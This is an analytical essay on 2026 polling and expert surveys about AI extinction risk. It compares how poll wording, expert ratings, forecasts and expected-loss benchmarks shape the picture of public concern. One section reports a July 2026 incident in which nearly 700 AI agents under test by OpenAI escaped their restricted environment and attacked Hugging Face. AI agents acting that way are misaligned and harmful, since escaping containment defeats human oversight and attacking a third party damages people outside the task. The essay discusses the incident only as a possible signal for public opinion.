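Two polls from September 2026 suggest far more concern about extinction than YouGov found in 2023. Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of it and 26% a moderate risk. Politico combined these groups in its headline, which Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes as "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day". A Quinnipiac poll published on 30 September found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

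The figures of 46%, 63% and 73% do not show that concern has risen by more than a third, because the questions are too different to compare. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival, which is easier to agree with than YouGov's question about AI causing the end of the human race. Politico's total includes everyone who saw a moderate risk, and some of them may feel quite calm about it. The share choosing the strongest answer has hardly changed. In 2023, 17% of Americans told YouGov that extinction by AI was very likely, and in 2026, 17% told Public First that it was almost certain. "Almost certain" is the stronger phrase, so there may have been some increase. Some of the 17% may also have picked the most dramatic answer without meaning it literally.

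Public First put the same questions to more than 2,000 people in each of Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France. Across these countries and the United States, between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk, according to Irtafax, and an average of 12% thought destruction almost certain. Americans were towards the top on both measures, but the results are similar enough that American politics can't be the main source of the concern.

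If concern about extinction did rise, the demand for a pause did not rise with it.

| Poll | Wording | For a pause | Against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouGov, early April 2023 | Six months, with the open letter's warning | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, second poll | Six months, no arguments given | 57% | 22% |
| Rethink Priorities, late April 2023 | Open letter, with both sides mentioned | 51% | 25% |
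| Politico, September 2026 | Pause more advanced models, or continue | 48% | 31% |

The 2026 question set no time limit and offered continued development as the alternative, so the small decline may not be real. But if dread turned into demands for action, support for a pause should have clearly increased. In 2026, at least 15% of Americans saw a moderate or greater risk to humanity but did not choose a pause. That is nearly a quarter of the 63% who saw such a risk, and the share is larger if some people wanted a pause only for other reasons, such as jobs.

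Many of them may prefer something milder. Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, and 30% chose to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found Americans wanted AI slower but not stopped. A two-way choice makes people who want to slow down pick one side or the other, so both sides look more extreme than they are.

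Demand for action is also strong where the harm is local and visible. Common Dreams describes an Associated Press poll in which about 60% of Americans supported limits on new data centres, which house the computers that run AI, and shared concerns about water supplies and electricity prices. Support for limits was similar in both parties. A pause was favoured by 58% of 2024 Democratic voters and 44% of Trump voters, even though 17% of each group thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

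### Whether the Hugging Face breach acted as a signal

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nearly 700 agents coordinated the attack, according to a report covered in AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (August 2026). The breach looks like a natural test of signal potential, the degree to which people read a small accident as a warning of worse. As at Three Mile Island, the direct harm was small compared with what the accident suggested about the developers' control of their systems. *Politico*, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's report on the September poll, lists the attack among the reasons for Americans' alarm.

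To show that, a pollster would need to have asked the same question before and after the event. The dates matter more than usual because the event unfolded over several days. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) covers an attack of 11–13 July, which Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July and OpenAI traced to its own agents on 20 July.

| Poll | When people answered | What they could have known |
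| --- | --- | --- |
| Chapman | Spring 2026 | Nothing |
| Quinnipiac, first 2026 poll | By 30 March | Nothing |
| Annenberg, second 2026 wave | 16 June–19 July | Nothing until the last few days, and not that OpenAI's agents were responsible |
| Politico | 13–15 September | The breach, the August reports and the warnings that followed |
| Quinnipiac, second 2026 poll | By 30 September | The same |

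Chapman's results therefore have nothing to do with the breach. According to Chapman University's *What are Americans really afraid of?* (2025), the survey usually takes place in spring and the results appear in autumn, so a reader who saw AI enter the top ten after a summer of alarming news could easily connect the two. Readers could make a similar mistake with the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which came out on 10 August but used answers collected by 19 July.

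Only Quinnipiac has comparable polls from before and after the breach. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September the figure was 53%. Opinion had soured before the breach and barely changed afterwards. In Japan, by contrast, negative opinions of nuclear power more than doubled within six months of Fukushima. Fukushima was a far worse accident, but signal potential is supposed to make people react even to small accidents.

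That comparison may not be the right test, though. A signal should change what people expect of a future disaster, and someone can take the breach very seriously without expecting a chatbot to harm them on an ordinary day. Quinnipiac's question about human survival would be the right measure, but its March release gives no earlier figure to compare with the 73%. In the September poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous agents doing so. The breach had therefore not persuaded most Americans that runaway agents were the greater danger, although the 33% might still be much higher than it was in spring.

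YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18–21 September, does describe an increase in concern. But in the two months between the Hugging Face breach and the poll, current and former employees of Anthropic had warned that AI could kill everyone, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development. People may have reacted to these warnings without ever hearing of the breach. The two causes are also hard to separate in principle, because an incident can change what experts say, and the public may then respond to the experts. Something like that happened after Three Mile Island, when much of the effect came through regulators.

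A better test would be a third round of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey in autumn. The center asked its core questions about AI in February and March and again in June and July, with more than 1,300 people each time. If, for example, concern rose by two points between those rounds, another two-point rise by the third would continue the trend, and only a larger rise would point to something new. It would also help to ask people whether they had heard of the breach, as long as the analysis allowed for the possibility that people who follow AI news were more worried to begin with.

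### Whether familiarity lowers fear

If people fear AI because it is new, their fear should fade as they get used to it. Chapman found in 2026 that people who use AI a lot worry about it less. YouGov had found the reverse in April 2023, when 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never did.

Age explains some of the 2023 gap in concern between frequent users and non-users. Among adults under 30, 60% were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those over 65, and young people were probably more likely to use AI. But age alone would produce a 26-point gap only if almost all the frequent users were young and almost all the non-users were old. Non-users were also much more likely to answer "not sure" about a pause, and if they were equally unsure about extinction, part of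 the gap came from their having no opinion. They were about as concerned as users about nuclear weapons (69% against 70%), so they weren't calmer about everything.

The two surveys also asked about different things. Someone may find through daily use that AI seems less likely to wreck the economy, yet conclude from its abilities that a future version could be dangerous. The users have changed too. In early 2023 they were people who had sought out a new product, many perhaps because they had been reading about its dangers. By 2026 they included people whose employers had given it to them.

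Trends over time suggest that familiarity is not calming Americans overall. Quinnipiac reported in March 2026 that use of AI had risen while opinions of it had worsened. TechRadar (2026) cites Pew Research Center figures showing that the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026.

Using AI could still calm people despite these trends. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that 60% of non-users and 40% of users expect AI to do more harm than good, and that the gap exists because using AI changes people's minds. If the share of users grows from 40% to 60%, the national figure should fall from 52% to 48%. Quinnipiac's actual figure rose by 11 points in a year. Either familiarity has little effect, or something else raised concern among users, non-users or both by enough to outweigh it.

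To find out which, researchers would have to follow the same people as they start using AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center groups respondents in its two 2026 surveys by how much they use AI, but comparing a group between surveys can mislead even when the questions are identical. If the calmest non-users started using AI between the two surveys, non-users would appear more worried in the second, even if nobody had changed their mind.

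By the time of the 2013 replication, people had come to see nuclear power as well understood but still dreaded it. If AI follows the same course, its unknown-risk rating may fall as people get used to it, while its dread rating stays the same.

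## What concern about AI can be measured against

Concern about AI can be too high or too low only relative to a benchmark. People in the debate use at least four, often without naming them.

| Benchmark | Verdict it tends to give | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded harm | Fear of an AI catastrophe is excessive, because none has happened | It counts nothing until the harm arrives |
| Expert risk ratings | The public worries too much, if the experts are academic AI researchers | The verdict depends on who counts as an expert |
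| Expert probabilities of catastrophe | Too little concern at high estimates, too much at low ones | The estimates differ enormously |
| Effort spent on prevention | Companies and governments do too little | The right effort also depends on whether prevention works |

A person can be over-concerned by one benchmark and under-concerned by another without any contradiction.

### Recorded harm

Harm that has already happened is the easiest benchmark to defend, and it is why many people think the public over-feared nuclear power. It works less well for AI, even for ordinary harms, because it is often hard to tell what AI contributed. A reactor accident happens in a known place on a known day, whereas a fraud that used a cloned voice may look like any other fraud in crime statistics. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* cites FBI figures for reported losses from cyber-enabled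 crime, which rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. AI tools spread over the same period, but the totals include crimes that involved no AI.

Advanced AI has never caused a catastrophe, so measuring concern against past harm makes any concern about one excessive. By the same reasoning, fear of atomic bombs would have been excessive until August 1945. This benchmark also gives little weight to events such as the Hugging Face breach, which did limited direct damage.

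### Academic experts and the public

When no record exists, an obvious substitute is to ask people who know the technology. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 119 academic AI experts to rate their 71 statements about the next ten years and compared the ratings with those of the 1,100 Germans they had already surveyed. The scale again runs from −100 to 100.

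| Average rating | Experts | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected to happen | 25 | 13 |
| Risk | 19 | 35 |
| Benefit | 15 | −5 |
| Overall value | −4 | −20 |

The experts expected more of these futures to come true than the public did, and saw less risk and more benefit in them. Risk also counted for less in the experts' overall value ratings, about a third as much as benefit, compared with about half as much among the public. In the formula that predicts a person's rating, the coefficients for risk and benefit were −.195 and .623 for experts, and −.361 and .703 for the public.

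This difference in weighting sounds important, but it doesn't explain why the public is gloomier. The formulas also contain a constant, −10.1 for the experts and −3.6 for the public. Putting the public's average ratings of risk (34.7) and benefit (−5.2) through the experts' formula gives

−10.1 − 0.195 × 34.7 − 0.623 × 5.2 = −20.1

and the public's actual average was −19.7. If the public weighed things as the experts do but kept its own ratings, it would like these futures no better. The two groups disagree because they see different amounts of risk and benefit.

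They also disagree much more about some statements than others.

| In ten years | Expected: experts | Expected: public | Risk: experts | Risk: public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI drives cars independently | 60 | 69 | −11 | 36 |
| AI is more intelligent than humans | −6 | 18 | 16 | 49 |
| Humans can no longer control AI | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
| AI destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |
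| AI destroys many jobs | 57 | 46 | 46 | 49 |
| AI supervises our private life | 61 | 56 | 65 | 67 |
| AI knows everything about me | 35 | 44 | 74 | 61 |

Each statement received only about 25 expert ratings, so the average expert rating has a margin of error of roughly 25 points. The gaps between public and expert ratings on driverless cars and machine intelligence are too large to be due to chance, while those on jobs and surveillance are negligible. Measured against the experts, people are too concerned about driverless cars, which agrees with the crash data, and about as concerned as they should be about surveillance.

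The experts' −76 for the destruction of humanity may not be a flat dismissal. If raters used the scale as a probability, with −100 for 0% and 100 for 100%, −76 would mean 12%. Probably few of them thought of it that way, but someone who believes there is a 1 in 10 chance of disaster would naturally tick a box close to "will not happen".

There are reasons not to treat these 119 people as the standard of correct concern. More than half (62) described themselves as having basic knowledge or being well-informed, not as experts. They were asked about danger to themselves, and people who work on AI may have less to fear from it. For the statement that AI threatens their own professional future, the experts' risk rating was −13 and the public's was 15. The experts' ratings may also partly reflect a general liking or dislike of AI. If that one feeling explained the link between their risk and benefit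 ratings, the two should correlate at −.30, and they do. The public's ratings passed the same test.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, found AI researchers and the public closer together. They surveyed 4,260 researchers who had published AI papers in June and July 2024 and compared the answers with British opinion polls from 2023. When asked to choose from a list of AI's possible negative effects, both groups had the same top three: disinformation, use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. O'Donovan and colleagues had expected the groups to differ markedly, and concluded that researchers' views are more ordinary than public debate suggests.

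Researchers and the public agree about which harms come first but disagree about how much those harms matter against the benefits. In one study, 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could have no positive effect on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. Brauner and colleagues also found a larger gap on benefit (20 points) than on risk (15 points). Both studies suggest that the public's pessimism has as much to do with seeing little use in AI as with exaggerating its dangers, so a campaign to correct people's fears would not address their doubts about its usefulness.

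O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers what one thing worried them most. About 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 10% misuse. The 3% figure is low partly because worries about alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%), unspecified safety (2%) and human disempowerment (1%) were counted separately. Together with existential risk, they come to at most 12%, about the same as malicious use. Because the question asked only for the greatest worry, it also doesn't count researchers who take a catastrophe seriously but worry more about something else. Only 7.6% of those invited responded, and O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that they may not be typical. Researchers in companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI.

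### Specialists in AI risk

People who study AI risks professionally are much more pessimistic. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 of them from 37 countries, run in three rounds from September to November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each risk they knew about, participants spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Someone who gave the levels 10, 20, 30, 20 and 20 points would put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the expected severity at 3.2.

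They did this for two futures, one in which governments and companies carry on as they do now and one in which they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These five risks had the highest expected severity.

| Risk | Expected severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
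| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks were each given at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding from this that some catastrophe is almost certain, because the outcomes are probably correlated and nobody was asked for a combined probability. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸).

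"Catastrophic" can also mean very different things: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. American regulators value preventing one death at more than $10 million, and at that rate a $100 billion loss is equivalent to fewer than 10,000 deaths. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after pilot testing, because some listed harms already cost more than that each year. They concede that the thresholds for different harms may not be equivalent. If raters were thinking of money, a 12.8% chance of catastrophe from false information is a much milder claim than it sounds.

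The main warning from Saeri and colleagues is that experts who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that participants rated only the risks in their own field, where their concern may be greatest. Of 826 people whom the team invited directly or through a colleague, 163 took part. The other 109 participants came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks. The participants are also specialists without a record as forecasters, and the team notes that in long-range forecasting, specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

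The specialists' concern does not closely follow their own severity ratings. They ranked people's overreliance on AI twentieth for severity, but it came eighth when they were asked to name the three risks that worried them most. If experts' worry differs from their own estimates of harm, a similar difference among the public isn't obviously a sign of ignorance.

### Probabilities of catastrophe

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its main question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part. The median answer to this question was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

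The latest round took place in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the median had risen from 5% to 10%, while the mean had risen only two points, to 18.3%. The median may exaggerate the change in opinion because people tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift among those near the middle can move it straight from 5% to 10%.

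Individual answers vary far more than either average suggests. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, some as high as 100%. He points out that non-experts can usually rely on a consensus of experts, but that there is none here.

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the survey, by asking for forecasts, treats researchers as though they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing of the extinction question. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader replies that misunderstandings, perhaps partly caused by overly brief write-ups, have led people to underrate the method. Only about 10% of the researchers invited in 2024 responded, and results can depend heavily on who answers. For example,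 before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience's median answer to a nearly identical question was in the 40–60% range.

A newer Cybernews poll, conducted from 1 to 9 October 2026, surveyed only 103 researchers, too few to settle anything. Playtech's Romanian report on it, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, says about 30% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 8% found it not at all plausible. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites two individual researchers' estimates of the risk of extinction. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

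AI systems cannot settle the disagreement either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that when 241 models were asked AI Impacts' question, their typical answer matched the researchers' median. But language models learn from text that includes earlier surveys and the arguments about them, so their answers are not independent evidence.

Forecasters tend to give lower figures. Saeri and colleagues cite a tournament in which forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked the panel about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population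 within five years. The median expert's answer depended on how fast AI develops.

| Pace of AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The panel also estimated the chance that AI will cause a much smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 70% for superforecasters, 62% for experts and 35% for the public. By this benchmark, the public's expectations of harm are too low. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that the public sees more risk than academics do, because the academics were rating how risky a future would be for them, while the panel was estimating whether a disaster would happen. Portfolio reports that on an earlier set of questions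 from the same panel, the public expected less AI progress than experts in 71% of forecasts. People who expect less progress may also expect fewer accidents.

Public answers to such questions can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a survey that accompanied the tournament, the public's median estimate of existential risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the format of the question changed. In a discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one of the institute's employees says the size of this effect was a surprise, but thinks it mattered less for the tournament's experts because most already had considered views. That is plausible, though nobody seems to have tested the effect on the experts.

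In a 2024 assessment for the American government, RAND concluded that the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes would stay constant or fall over the next decade, and that the risk from nuclear war, pandemics and severe climate change appeared to be rising, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. RAND did not settle on a figure for AI, and the uncertainties were so large that it could not determine the size of the change in risk with any confidence. If specialists can't say how much the danger from AI is changing, it is hard to fault the public for misjudging it.

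### An expected-loss calculation

Concern has no natural unit, so nobody can convert "very concerned" into a number of deaths. But we can ask whether one danger deserves more concern than another. Road accidents are a useful comparison. They kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, or about 6 million over five years. If concern should be proportional to expected deaths, then someone who is as concerned about an AI catastrophe before 2031 as about road deaths over the same period should put the expected deaths from such a catastrophe at about 6 million.

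The Forecasting Research Institute's catastrophe kills at least 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people. With the median expert's figure for slow progress, the expected loss is

0.0008 × 800 million = 640,000 deaths

which is about a ninth of the road toll, so this person is over-concerned about AI. With the figure for rapid progress it is

0.01 × 800 million = 8 million deaths

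which is a third more than the road toll, so the same person is under-concerned. The two dangers are level when the chance of catastrophe is 6 ÷ 800, or 0.75%. The tournament estimates that Saeri and colleagues cite for a similar catastrophe by 2030 run from 0.01% to 0.35%, and all of them fall on the side of over-concern.

Whether AI deserves more concern than road accidents depends here on how fast AI is assumed to develop. Both figures come from the same panel, so the difference between them doesn't come from optimists and pessimists disagreeing. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, someone who accepted both figures would have to think rapid progress about 73% likely before AI deserved as much concern as road accidents.

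The size of the disaster matters just as much. The 800 million figure is a minimum. If the catastrophe killed all 8 billion people, even the low probability would give 6.4 million expected deaths, slightly more than the number from road accidents. The calculation also counts only losses, and including benefits would favor less concern. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that forecasters connect rapid progress with over a million fewer deaths from certain diseases and a ten-year rise in life expectancy. Those benefits bear on whether AI is worth developing. They are a poor reason to worry less about the danger, just as a patient who rightly agrees to an operation still has reason to care whether the surgeon is competent.

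### Effort spent on prevention

The remaining benchmark compares what institutions do about a danger with what its size would justify. *Unmitigated?* (2026) compares the Delphi panel's estimates with the share of the world's 100 and 1,000 largest companies that acknowledge each AI risk. The estimates in the table are for severe or catastrophic harm by 2030, so they are higher than those for catastrophe alone.

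| Risk | Experts' chance of severe or catastrophic harm | Top 100 companies that acknowledge it | Top 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False information | 52% | 16% | 9% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 50% | 35% | 16% |
| AI security vulnerabilities | 44% | 15% | 2% |
| Discrimination | 39% | 41% | 19% |
| Loss of human agency | 36% | 4% | 0.4% |

Companies acknowledge discrimination more often than false information, although the experts thought severe harm from false information more likely. Companies may be responding to the law, since an employer can face a lawsuit over a biased hiring tool but rarely over damage to public knowledge. They can also acknowledge a risk without spending money on it. These figures therefore suggest that corporate attention matches the experts' estimates poorly, but they don't measure how far companies' efforts fall short.

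The right amount of effort depends on how much it would reduce the danger, as well as on how large the danger is. The Delphi panel thought that pragmatic efforts would lower the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by about 10 percentage points. If the catastrophe is a $100 billion loss, that reduction is worth $10 billion. If it is a million deaths, each valued at $10 million, the reduction is worth $1 trillion. The budget that the panel's estimates justify can therefore differ a hundredfold depending on the loss assumed. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost, and they note that a catastrophic risk nobody can reduce may call for a different response, such as restricting deployment.

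Effort and probability also affect each other. A reader commenting on Hanania's article points out that optimistic forecasters may be assuming that governments will restrict AI, in which case their low figures are no argument against restrictions. Williams's 70% is conditional on nobody acting. An estimate of the danger is therefore a poor guide to the effort needed unless the forecaster has said how much effort they assumed.

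Another reader argues that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same policy, which is to cut the risk by several orders of magnitude. This is probably right for cheap measures, but it goes too far for expensive ones, because cutting a 17% risk is worth more than eight times as much as cutting a 2% risk by the same proportion. Researchers also agree more about cheap measures than about probabilities. In AI Impacts' latest survey, 72% wanted more research on AI safety, although almost half put the chance of the worst outcomes below 10%. They were evenly divided over the pace of development, with 34% preferring faster progress and 34% slower.
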